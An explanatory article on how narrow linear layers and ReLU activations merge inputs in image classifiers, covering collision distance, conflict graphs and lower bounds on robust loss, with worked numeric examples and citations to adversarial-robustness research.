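# How narrow linear layers and ReLU activations merge inputs and limit the adversarial robustness of neural networks

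## What does it mean for a layer to merge two inputs?

A neural network that classifies images works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, and the last list determines the class. Some layers lose information and merge two different images, which means they output the same numbers for both. Merging is harmless if both images show a cat, but if one shows a cat and the other a dog, every later layer gets identical numbers for both, so the network will misclassify at least one of them.

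Merging matters for adversarial robustness, which is how well a classifier holds up when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. An attacker can exploit a layer that merges a slightly altered cat with a slightly altered dog, even if the layer doesn't merge the originals. Linear layers with fewer outputs than inputs make this easier, as does the ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) uses this observation to derive a limit on how robust any network with given first layers can be.

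### The layer formula

A standard layer does two things. It multiplies its input x, a vector, by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b (the bias). Then it applies a fixed function, the activation, to each coordinate of the result. With the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the activation, the whole layer is

y = max(0, Wx + b),

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. Training sets the numbers in W and b. A network chains such layers, with the y of one serving as the x of the next. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

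Convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, slide one small set of weights across the picture. They fit the same formula. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats a convolutional layer without its activation as a linear operator, so we can write it as a matrix W, though W may be very large.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how merging happens. If W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and b is (0, −1), the first output is the sum of the two inputs and the second is their difference minus one.

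| Input x | Wx + b | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (4, −3) | (4, 0) |

Before the ReLU, the three results differ, and anyone who knew W and b could recover each input by solving two equations in two unknowns. After the ReLU, the inputs (2, 2) and (1, 3) have the same output, so no later layer can separate them. The linear step can merge inputs too. If we delete the second row of W, the layer has two inputs and one output, and all three inputs give 4.

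*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) notes that a ReLU layer with a square weight matrix W always merges some inputs, whatever the numbers in W. If W has no inverse, the linear step already merges some inputs. If W has an inverse, some input x makes every coordinate of Wx negative. The input 2x does too, so the ReLU sends both to the zero vector. Adding a bias only changes how far from the origin such a pair lies.

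### Representations, injective maps and fibres

An input's representation at a layer is the vector that the layer outputs for that input. A feature extractor is the part of a network from the input up to some chosen layer, with its weights held fixed. Any classifier can follow it. Choosing the first layer, then the second, and so on gives a series of feature extractors that we can examine separately.

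A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Fibres are useful for describing a feature extractor that is not injective. A fibre is the set of all inputs that the extractor maps to one given output, and papers on invariance usually call it a "pre-image". A collision is a pair of different inputs in the same fibre.

In the example above, the fibre of (4, 1) is the single point (3, 1), so the layer merges nothing there. The fibre of (4, 0) is the ray of points whose coordinates add up to 4 and whose first coordinate is at most 2.5. The fibre of (0, 0) is a wedge of the plane, since both outputs are zero wherever the sum and the difference of the coordinates are small enough. The same layer can therefore keep some inputs distinct and merge others, depending on which outputs the ReLU sets to zero.

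If the first layer maps two inputs to the same representation, no later layer can separate them. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, give this as a reason to study layers one at a time. However, a later layer may merge points that the earlier layers never output. Puthawala and colleagues give a simple example in which a second ReLU, with no weights of its own, follows an injective ReLU layer. The second ReLU merges all negative numbers, but the first layer outputs none, so the two together are still injective. Whether a layer's merging affects the network therefore depends on what the layers before it output.

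A layer in a trained network can merge inputs that look very different. Behrmann and colleagues studied a fully connected network whose first layer has 100 ReLU units. They altered an image of a handwritten "3" to look like a "6" and, separately, like a "4", without changing the first layer's output at all. Whatever weights the later layers have, they must assign all three images the same class. However, these changes were large enough to turn one digit into another, so an attacker limited to small changes might not be able to make them.

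### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be no larger than the attacker's budget, ε, and its size is commonly measured by the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. For example, a change of (0.3, −0.4) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4.

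The gap between the two norms is small with two coordinates but large on images. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.3 produces a perturbation of size 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 in ℓ2, so budgets in the two norms can't be compared directly. Bhagoji and colleagues plot their MNIST results over ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 6.

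In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST in the ordinary way and reached 99.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 6.4% when they attacked the network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, using a quick method that moves every pixel once in whichever direction raises the network's error.

Adversarial robustness tests stop making sense when an attacker may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey before it reaches the first layer, so no classifier can tell the images apart. A layer that merges inputs can give different images the same output after smaller changes.

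To compare classifiers one needs a single number. A loss measures how wrong a classifier is on one example. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, while cross-entropy loss grows as the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class shrinks. Robust loss is the average loss when the attacker makes the worst change that the budget allows to every example:

robust loss = average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum, over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of the loss on (x + δ, y) ].

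Here y is the correct class. When ε = 0, this is the ordinary average loss, and it cannot decrease as ε grows.

The two losses can favour different classifiers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on unaltered points. But every point lies within ε of a stripe of the other class, so an attacker can always cause an error, and the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Its robust error of 50% is the lowest possible on this problem.

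### How networks are trained

Benign training is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on unaltered examples, with no attacker involved. The MNIST network that fell to 6.4% was trained this way.

Adversarial training tries to minimize the robust loss instead. Each step creates a new attack on the current batch of examples, usually through many small changes that raise the loss while staying within the budget, and then updates the weights using the altered examples. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack in their main comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the corresponding accuracies were 87.3% and 45.8%.

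TRADES, a training method introduced by Zhang and colleagues, uses a loss with two terms. The first is the usual loss on the clean example. The second measures how much the network's output changes between the clean example and an attacked copy, without using the correct class. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight on the second term from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6%.

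### Too sensitive and too invariant

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two opposite ways a network can fail. A network is too sensitive when a small input change that preserves the true class changes the output a lot. It is too invariant when an input change that alters the true class, often a large one, leaves the output unchanged.

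A linear layer that maps (x₁, x₂) to (100x₁, x₂) is injective, so it merges no inputs, but it is sensitive to x₁, since changing x₁ by 0.01 moves the output by 1. A layer that maps (x₁, x₂) to x₂ alone is invariant to x₁, so it merges any two inputs that differ only in x₁, however large the difference. If the true class depends on x₁, this second layer discards information the classifier needs.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defences against sensitivity attacks made models more vulnerable to invariance attacks, which change the class a person sees without changing the model's answer.

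Merging is the strictest form of invariance, because the representation does not change at all when the input does. Small attacks seem to be a matter of sensitivity, but Jacobsen and colleagues show that the same misclassified point can be an example of either failure, depending on the starting image. Reaching the point from an image of its true class flips the network's answer, while reaching it from an image of the class the network predicts changes the true class and leaves the answer the same.

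### When merging does harm

A classifier has to merge some inputs. It must give thousands of different pictures of a "3" the same answer, so the map from picture to class cannot be injective. Shifting a digit slightly to the left or covering a corner of the image doesn't change its class, and Behrmann and colleagues note that shrinking the input space along such uninformative directions can be crucial for telling classes apart. If a layer gives two pictures of a "3" the same representation, the task loses nothing it requires, because a later layer that labels that representation "3" is right about both.

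If a layer merges a "3" and a "6", both images have the same representation, so the network gives them the same label, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Training the later layers further cannot fix this, because their input no longer contains any difference between the two images.

The small layer from the table shows how an attacker can exploit this. Suppose that (3, 1) belongs to class A and (1, 3) to class B. The layer maps them to different representations, (4, 1) and (4, 0). If the attacker moves the first point to (2.5, 1.5), an ℓ2 distance of about 0.71, its representation becomes (4, 0), the same as that of the class B point. If the rest of the network assigns (4, 0) to class B, the attack succeeds. If it assigns (4, 0) to class A, it misclassifies the second point even without an attack. Without the layer, the attacker would have to move both points to the midpoint (2,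 2) to make them collide, which takes a budget of about 1.41, so the ReLU halves the budget needed.

As in this example, merging reduces robustness only when the merged inputs come from different classes and the attacker can reach them within the budget. For real data, Bhagoji and colleagues record the pairs that meet both conditions in a conflict graph, and from it they compute the smallest robust loss that any classifier on top of a fixed feature extractor could have. An injective feature extractor adds nothing to that loss, however badly it distorts its inputs, because later layers could in principle undo the distortion, as Wang and Cullina (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*. This method therefore attributes only the damage from merging to individual layers. For a given network, we still need to find out which layers merge inputs of different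 classes within an attacker's reach, and how much this reduces robustness.

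## How does merging limit what every later layer can do?

Even without any layers, an attacker with a large enough perturbation budget can make two images identical by changing both. The data and the budget alone therefore set a limit on robustness, which a layer that merges inputs can tighten but not loosen. To measure how much harm a layer does, we compare the limit for the raw inputs with the limit for the layer's output.

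### Conflicts between inputs

An attacker can change an example u into any input within a ball of radius ε around it. Two examples of different classes conflict when their balls overlap. If x̃ lies in both balls, the attacker can turn either example into x̃, and whatever class the classifier gives x̃ is wrong for at least one of them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calls such a pair adversarially indistinguishable. Robust loss counts the worst attack on each example separately, so the attacker doesn't have to change both at once.

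Two examples u and v conflict when ε is at least half the distance between them, because the attacker can then move both to their midpoint. A smaller budget is not enough, since two examples within ε of the same point x̃ are at most 2ε apart by the triangle inequality. The same rule holds for the ℓ∞ norm.

Under attack, every classifier gets at least one example wrong in each conflicting pair. If a set of n equally likely examples contains m conflicting pairs that share no examples, every classifier gets at least m examples wrong, so its robust error is at least m/n. The 2019 paper proves that this limit is exact for two classes. If m is the largest possible number of conflicting pairs that share no examples, some classifier gets exactly m examples wrong under attack. For a finite set of examples, the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about pairing the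 points of a graph.

Neural networks usually output probabilities and train on cross-entropy loss, which an error count doesn't measure. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to any loss that depends on the probability of the correct class. For 5,000 images of a "3" and 5,000 of a "7" from MNIST, the lowest possible cross-entropy stayed at zero up to an ℓ2 budget of about 3, so hardly any "3" in the set can lie much closer than 6 to a "7". For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, it stayed at zero up to a budget of about 4.

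### Collision distance

When a feature extractor f comes before the classifier, the attacker only needs to turn u and v into two inputs, ũ and ṽ, that f merges, rather than into the same input.

The collision distance is the smallest budget that allows this:

ε_f(u, v) = the smallest value of max(‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖) over all ũ and ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ).

The formula takes the larger of the two changes because one budget applies to both examples. If f is injective, ũ and ṽ must be the same input, so the collision distance is half the distance between u and v. If f is not injective, the attacker can still move both examples to the midpoint, but smaller changes may be enough, so the collision distance is at most half the distance between u and v.

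Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate the definition with an extractor that only applies a ReLU to each of two coordinates. The example points u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5) are about 12.04 apart, so without the extractor they would conflict at a budget of 6.02. With it, the attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5). Each move has length 5, and the ReLU gives both points the representation (4, 0). The representations cannot match if both moves are shorter than 5, so the collision distance is 5.

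### The conflict graph

The conflict graph has one point for each example and a line between two examples of different classes whenever their collision distance is at most ε.

The graph depends on the data, the extractor f and the budget ε. With the data and f fixed, raising ε can add lines but never remove any. If f leaves its input unchanged, the graph is the input-space graph from the 2019 and 2021 papers, so the older bound is the special case of a network with no layers.

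### Why conflicting examples share one unit of probability

For an example u, let q_u be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to u's correct class when the attacker makes the worst change within the budget. If the conflict graph joins u and v, then

q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

To prove this, let u belong to class A and v to class B, and let g be the classifier that follows the extractor. Because u and v conflict, the attacker can change u to some ũ and v to some ṽ that have the same representation z. At ũ, the probability of class A is the one g assigns to it at z. Since q_u is the lowest value over all attacks on u, it is at most this probability. Likewise, q_v is at most the probability that g assigns to class B at z. With two classes, these probabilities add up to 1, so q_u + q_v is at most 1.

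The proof holds for any function g, whether g is a single linear layer, a hundred more layers, or a table that lists an answer for every possible representation.

The converse also holds. If a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each example, satisfies the inequality for every line in the graph, then some classifier achieves at least these probabilities. Bhagoji and colleagues build one that gives class A, at each representation z, the largest number belonging to any class A example that the attacker can move to z, or zero if there is no such example. Class B gets the remaining probability.

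Every class A example then receives at least its own number wherever the attacker moves it. Suppose the attacker moves a class B example v to z. Any class A example w that the attacker can also move to z conflicts with v, so q_w is at most 1 − q_v. Class A therefore gets at most 1 − q_v at z, which leaves at least q_v for class B.

Together, the two halves of the argument reduce a question about all possible classifiers to a minimization over a list of numbers. We choose one q for each example to minimize the average loss, subject to one inequality for each line. The loss on an example is −ln q for cross-entropy and 1 − q for the error rate, since a classifier that picks a class at random with the probabilities it outputs errs with probability 1 − q.

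### Two small graphs

Suppose the data consist of one "3" and one "7", equally likely and in conflict. The average cross-entropy is −½ ln q_u − ½ ln q_v. Since q_u and q_v add up to at most 1, their product is at most ¼, so the loss is at least ln 2 (about 0.693), which it reaches when both equal ½. The error rate is at least ½.

With two classes, 0.693 is also the highest value the bound can reach. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs ½ has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693, under any attack, so the best classifier can't do worse. The bound is 0 when no example conflicts with another, and 0.693 when no classifier using the representation can beat this constant guess under attack.

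Now let one "3", u, conflict with two 7s, v and w, and let all three be equally likely. The inequalities are q_u + q_v ≤ 1 and q_u + q_w ≤ 1. If we write t for q_u, the best choice for each "7" is 1 − t, and the average cross-entropy is

−⅓ ln t − ⅔ ln(1 − t).

This is lowest at t = ⅓, where it equals ⅓ ln 3 + ⅔ ln 1.5, or about 0.637. The average is lower than for the single pair, but the total over all examples rises from 1.39 to 1.91.

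The error rate is (1 + t)/3, which is lowest at t = 0, where it equals ⅓. Minimizing the error rate therefore means misclassifying the "3" and getting both 7s right. Cross-entropy is infinite at t = 0 because −ln 0 is infinite, and the best classifier for that loss assigns a probability of ⅓ to the "3".

The same calculation works for real conflict graphs, which have thousands of points. In the 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with a guess of one probability per class, equal to that class's share of the examples. In the graph above, this guess gives ⅓ for the "3" and ⅔ for the 7s, which is optimal. If the guess is not optimal, the algorithm splits the examples into two groups and repeats the procedure on each. It finds the bound for MNIST or CIFAR-10 in tens of seconds.

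### Why the bound cannot fall with depth

No later layer can separate merged inputs, so every collision persists when we add a layer to the extractor. Adding layers can shrink a pair's collision distance but can't increase it, and the conflict graph keeps all of its lines.

Each new line in the graph adds an inequality that the numbers q must satisfy, so the lowest possible loss stays the same or rises. The same result follows without the graph. Any classifier that uses the second layer's output is also a classifier that uses the first layer's output, because the second layer can count as part of the classifier. Starting from a deeper layer therefore adds no new classifiers to choose from and can't reduce the lowest possible loss.

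When the bound rises, the new layer has destroyed information that some classifier could have used against this attacker.

### Working with a partial list of collisions

After a ReLU, the exact collision distance can be hard to find, and a search may return a pair of changes that is larger than necessary. Such a pair still gives an upper bound. If it turns u and v into inputs ũ and ṽ with the same representation, the collision distance of u and v is at most the larger of the two changes. The graph therefore includes the line between u and v at any budget of at least that size.

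A search can miss lines, but every line it finds is real. Each missing line removes an inequality, which either lowers the calculated minimum loss or leaves it unchanged. In the example with one "3" and two 7s, if the search misses the collision between u and w, we would set q_w to 1 and the other two numbers to ½, for an average cross-entropy of ⅔ ln 2, or about 0.462. The true minimum is 0.637, so it is correct that no classifier gets below 0.462, but this bound is weaker than it could be.

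A computed bound can fall with depth even though the exact bound can't. If it does, the search has missed collisions at the deeper layer. One remedy is to carry over the collisions found at earlier layers, since they all remain valid. A low computed bound at a deep layer is harder to interpret than a high one, because it may reflect a weak search rather than a robust representation.

### Why closeness between representations is not enough

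A small distance between f(u) and f(v) does not reliably mean that the pair is vulnerable. Bhagoji and colleagues show why with an extractor that maps a point in the plane to arctan(x₂/x₁), the angle between the horizontal axis and the line from the origin to the point.

The points u = (10, 0) and v, which lies at the same distance from the origin at an angle of 60°, have representations 0° and 60°. To make them collide, the attacker turns each by 30°, which takes a budget of 10 × sin 30° = 5, so their collision distance is 5. Shrinking both points towards the origin by a factor of 100, to u′ = (0.1, 0) and a matching v′, leaves the representations unchanged but reduces the collision distance to 0.05. Two pairs with identical representations can thus differ a hundredfold in the budget they require.

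The value f(u) alone doesn't determine how fast f changes around u. A small step near the origin can change the angle a lot, while the same step far from the origin barely changes it. We therefore have to look at the inputs to find out what an attacker can do.

The collision distance is not always a distance in the mathematical sense. The different points u and u′ lie on the same ray, so their collision distance is 0, and the same is true of v and v′. The route from u through u′ and v′ to v therefore has a total length of 0.05, while the direct collision distance from u to v is 5. With a true distance, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Linear layers are essentially the only case where the collision distance reduces to a distance between suitably rescaled representations.

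### Limits of the bound

The bound applies only to a finite set of examples. Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) found that it rises as the set grows, because a larger set contains more conflicts. They also tested 100-dimensional artificial data from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, for which they could calculate the true limit. At small budgets, the true limit was above zero, but the bound was zero because the samples contained no conflicts. In high dimensions, sampled points lie far apart even when the distributions overlap. The gap between the bound and the true limit grew with the dimension, so a bound from a few thousand images probably understates the limit for images in general.

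A bound of zero is weak evidence of robustness. If ε is less than half the smallest distance between examples of different classes, a classifier can store every example and give each input the class of the nearest one. No perturbation of size ε or less can make it misclassify those examples, but it may still do badly on new images.

The proof also assumes two classes. With more, three examples from three classes can collide at a single representation, which lines between pairs do not show. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, add a link for every such group. Suppose three equally likely examples of different classes all conflict with one another. If no single point is within reach of all three, each can be classified correctly with probability ½, so the lowest error rate is ½. If one point is within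 reach of all three, these probabilities must add up to at most 1, so the lowest error rate rises to ⅔.

Leaving out the larger groups still gives a valid lower bound, for the same reason that a partial list of collisions does. It may also loosen the bound only slightly. In tests on three classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found that the bound from pairs alone matched the exact one until the error passed 0.4.

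Finally, the bound allows the classifier after the extractor to be any function. Real networks have a fixed architecture and learn by gradual adjustment, so training can reach far fewer functions, and their robust loss can only be higher than the bound. The gap varies a lot. On two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the 2021 paper compared an adversarially trained network with the input-space bound at an ℓ2 budget of 5. The network's cross-entropy on its training images was 0.451, and the bound was 0.401.

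The gap was much wider when Dai and colleagues trained a network with TRADES to tell planes, birds and ships apart in CIFAR-10. Its error under attack was not much better than 0.6 at a budget where the best possible error was close to zero. Always answering "ship" would give an error of 0.67. The network may be unable to represent a good enough function, or training may fail to find one, and their experiments do not show which.

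## Why does a linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs bring classes closer together?

A linear layer with 784 inputs and 300 outputs must lose some differences between images, because 300 equations can't determine 784 unknowns. To give two images the same output, an attacker only has to remove the differences that the layer keeps, which usually takes smaller changes than making the images identical. We can calculate exactly how much smaller for the linear part of a layer, without the ReLU.

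### The null space

The null space of a matrix W is the set of vectors z with Wz = 0. Adding such a vector to an input does not change the output, since W(x + z) + b = Wx + b. Conversely, if two inputs have the same output, their difference lies in the null space. Each fibre of a linear layer is therefore the null space shifted by any input in that fibre.

If W has n columns and r linearly independent rows, its null space has n − r dimensions. For a layer with 784 inputs and 300 outputs, r is at most 300, so the null space has at least 484 dimensions. The directions at right angles to the null space form the row space, which consists of all linear combinations of the rows of W.

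Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, in *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (2026), counted the null-space dimensions in well-known image models. DeiT-Tiny, for example, cuts a picture into patches of 768 numbers each, and its first layer turns each patch into 192 numbers. That layer's null space has 576 dimensions, the difference between the two. They also took null-space vectors for ResNet-50, another image classifier, multiplied them by up to 2,048 and added them to a photograph. The picture became unrecognizable, but the network's prediction stayed the same.

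A change that lies in the null space causes no error on its own if the network classified the original picture correctly. The null space helps an attacker because the layer deletes whatever part of the difference between a "3" and a "7" lies in it, so the attacker doesn't have to use any of the perturbation budget on that part.

### Deriving the collision distance

Suppose an attacker changes two examples u and v by δ and δ′. They collide when W(u + δ) + b = W(v + δ′) + b. The bias cancels, which leaves

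W(δ − δ′) = W(v − u).

The attacker wants the larger of the two changes to be as small as possible. Bhagoji and colleagues begin by showing that the two changes can be equal and opposite. Take any δ and δ′ that satisfy the equation, and replace them with (δ − δ′)/2 and (δ′ − δ)/2. The difference between the new changes is still δ − δ′, so the equation still holds. By the triangle inequality, the length of each new change is at most the average of the two old lengths, so it can't exceed the larger one. The attacker therefore loses nothing by setting δ′ = −δ, and the equation becomes

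Wδ = ½W(v − u).

Adding Wu to both sides gives W(u + δ) = W(u + v)/2, so the altered u has the same output as the midpoint between u and v. The altered v has this output too. The layer therefore lets the attacker move each example to any input in the midpoint's fibre, whereas without the layer both examples would have to reach the midpoint itself.

To find the shortest δ, we use the singular value decomposition, which writes W as a product of three matrices:

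W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are r perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space. Σ is a diagonal matrix of r positive numbers, the singular values, and the columns of U are r perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Multiplying x by W then amounts to measuring x along each column of V, multiplying each measurement by its singular value, and adding up the columns of U in those amounts. Since none of these singular values is zero, UΣ is injective, and we can cancel it from both sides:

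Vᵀδ = ½Vᵀ(v − u).

This equation fixes the part of δ in the row space and leaves the part in the null space free. The two parts are perpendicular, so any null-space part only makes δ longer. The shortest choice has none. It is δ = ½VVᵀ(v − u), and its length is the collision distance:

ε_f(u, v) = ½‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖.

In other words, we project the difference between the two examples onto the row space and take half the length of the result.

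For example, let u = (0, 0) and v = (1, 4). They are √17 ≈ 4.12 apart, so without a layer their collision distance is 2.06. The layer W = [1 0] keeps only the first coordinate, where u and v differ by 1, so the collision distance falls to 0.5. The attacker moves u to (0.5, 0) and v to (0.5, 4), and the layer maps both to 0.5.

Other layers with a single output give different results for the same pair:

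| W | Collision distance of (0, 0) and (1, 4) |
|---|---|
| [1 4] | 2.06 |
| [0 1] | 2.00 |
| [1 1] | 1.77 |
| [1 0] | 0.50 |
| [4 −1] | 0 |

The row of the first matrix points from u to v, so the layer preserves the distance between them. The row of the last matrix is perpendicular to that direction, so the layer maps u and v to the same output even without any perturbation.

The formula lets the attacker use any vector as an input, including images with pixels darker than black or brighter than white. An attacker limited to valid images may need a larger budget.

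### A randomly oriented layer

If the row space has nothing to do with the data, projecting a difference between two inputs onto it is like projecting a fixed vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace. In high dimensions, this leaves about √(m/n) of the vector's length, as *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explains. On average, the projection shortens the vector as much as keeping only the first m coordinates shortens a random unit vector. The n squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/n, and m of them add up to about m/n. The remaining length is the square root of that sum.

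The table applies this to 784 inputs and the three first-layer widths that Bhagoji and colleagues tested. The last column starts with two images that are 6 apart, which is about as close as a "3" and a "7" from MNIST get.

| Outputs | Share of distance kept | Collision distance (3 without the layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| 75 | 0.31 | 0.9 |

Halving the width reduces the collision distance by a factor of √2, or about 30%.

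Individual pairs stay close to these values. According to *Two new Probability inequalities and Concentration Results* (2008), the squared length of the projection typically differs from m/n by about √m/n. With 300 outputs, the squared length is about 0.38 ± 0.02, so most pairs keep between 0.60 and 0.64 of their distance.

This is consistent with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which random projections approximately preserve the distances between points, because the lemma applies to projections that have been scaled up to offset the shrinkage. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the scaling factor as √(n/m). Scaling restores the distances between outputs, but it also enlarges the attacker's changes in the output by the same factor. The attacker's budget applies to the input, which scaling doesn't affect. In the formula, multiplying W by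 a constant changes Σ but not V, so the collision distance stays at about √(m/n) of its original value.

### What training changes

The random estimate fits a layer before training, because the weights are often drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, which favours no direction. Training then rotates the row space. The share of the distance between u and v that remains after the layer is the cosine of the angle between v − u and the row space, and after training it can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

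Pictures of a "3" and a "7" differ more along some directions in the 784-dimensional input space than along others, because strokes pass through the middle of the image and neighbouring pixels tend to change together. A layer with 300 outputs can therefore keep far more than 62% of the distance if its row space contains the directions in which the classes differ most, and less if it misses them. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the robustness of first layers of equal width depended on how they had trained the network, with ordinary training giving the least robust ones. Since the width was the same, the likely cause is the direction of the row space.

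Adversarial training seems to change the size of the null space very little. Ozbulak and colleagues counted 84 null directions in the first layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 and 83 in that of each of three adversarially trained versions. These layers are convolutional, and the counts apply to the weights for a single patch of the image.

Training can also leave some of the initial random weights unchanged. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of the first layer's W. If a coordinate is 0 in every training example, its weights keep their random starting values unless there is a penalty on large weights. Suppose the data vary only in the first of two coordinates, with u = (0, 0) and v = (2, 0). A layer [1 0] keeps their collision distance at 1. A leftover weight of 1 on the unused coordinate makes the layer [1 1] and reduces the collision distance to 0.71, because the attacker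 can now also change the output through the second coordinate, which carries no information. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies networks that start from random weights and train on data that occupy only some of the available dimensions.

### Losing a difference that doesn't matter

The collision distance reflects every difference the layer discards, including those unrelated to the class. In the example with u = (0, 0) and v = (1, 4), suppose that only the first coordinate determines the class and the second is noise. Discarding the noise is then sensible, but W = [1 0] still lowers the collision distance from 2.06 to 0.5. Only a classifier that had memorized the noise in these two examples could have had a margin of 2.06. A classifier that relied on the first coordinate would have a margin of at most 0.5, with or without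 the layer.

Some of the robustness that a narrow layer removes could therefore not have helped any classifier on new images. Defences that reduce an image's dimension before classifying it are based on the same reasoning.

A trained layer's null space may contain more than noise. *SING* (2026) examines the null space of the layer that maps a classifier's internal features to its class scores. The method removes the null-space part of an image's features, then uses a model that places images and words in a common space to measure how much the features' meaning changes. A large change means that the null space holds recognizable content, such as colours, textures or backgrounds. Whether losing a background does harm depends on the task and can't be determined from the formula.

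### Why tiny singular values count as fully preserved

The derivation cancels Σ, so the collision distance doesn't depend on the sizes of the non-zero singular values. Consider a layer that keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by s. With s = 0.001, our two examples have the outputs (0, 0) and (1, 0.004). The layer is still injective, so the collision distance remains 2.06. With s = 0, the second output changes by only 0.004, to (1, 0), but the collision distance drops to 0.5.

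The formula is correct in both cases because a later layer could recover the original input by multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000. However, a trained network may not learn to do this.

Other measures do depend on the singular values. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses the largest distance an attacker can move a representation. Doubling every weight in a linear layer doubles that distance but doesn't change the collision distance.

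Whether a wider layer is better can depend on the measure used. Ozbulak and colleagues expect compact networks to have fewer collisions. They prove that the smallest singular value of a random square matrix tends to shrink as the matrix grows, so larger layers come closer to merging inputs. For a 784 × 784 matrix of standard normal numbers, the smallest singular value is typically about 0.02 and the largest about 56, so the layer stretches one direction nearly 3,000 times as much as another. But the layer is still invertible, so it doesn't reduce collision distances. Adding a row to W never shrinks its row space, so widening a layer can raise collision distances but never lower them. This agrees with what Bhagoji and colleagues found when they narrowed their networks.

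Ozbulak and colleagues also suggest that their proof extends to non-square matrices, but it doesn't extend to clearly rectangular ones. The singular values of a random 300 × 784 matrix lie between roughly 11 and 45, so none is close to zero. A layer of this shape brings classes closer together by removing the differences between them along its 484 null directions, and it scales the other 300 directions fairly evenly.

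### Other ways of measuring the change

The argument for equal and opposite changes uses only the triangle inequality and the fact that δ and −δ have the same size, so it works for any norm. The collision distance is then the solution of

minimize ε subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and Wδ = ½W(v − u).

This is a convex program, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard software can find it. For the ℓ∞ norm, the first condition is that every coordinate of δ lies between −ε and ε, so the problem is a linear program.

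The shortcut through V works only for the ℓ2 norm, because in other norms adding a null-space vector can make δ smaller. For example, with W = [2 1] and the same u and v, the smallest δ in ℓ2 is (1.2, 0.6), whose largest coordinate is 1.2. Adding the null-space vector (−0.2, 0.4) gives (1, 1), which changes the output by the same amount but has a largest coordinate of 1. The ℓ∞ collision distance is therefore 1, compared with 2 without the layer.

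With many inputs, this can help the attacker a great deal. Suppose a layer outputs only the sum of 784 pixels, and two images differ by 1 in a single pixel. The collision distance is 0.5 in either norm without the layer, but with it the attacker can spread the change over all the pixels, which lowers the distance to about 0.018 in ℓ2 and 0.0006 in ℓ∞. Random layers also allow this spreading. *Democratic Representations* (2014) studies the same minimization for uses such as radio transmission, and finds that for random Gaussian matrices the solutions have entries that are all small and of similar size.

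### Layers with at least as many outputs as inputs

If W has at least as many rows as columns and full rank, its null space contains only the zero vector. The layer is then injective, so it leaves every collision distance unchanged. The same holds for batch normalization, which rescales and shifts each coordinate, as long as none of the scaling factors is zero.

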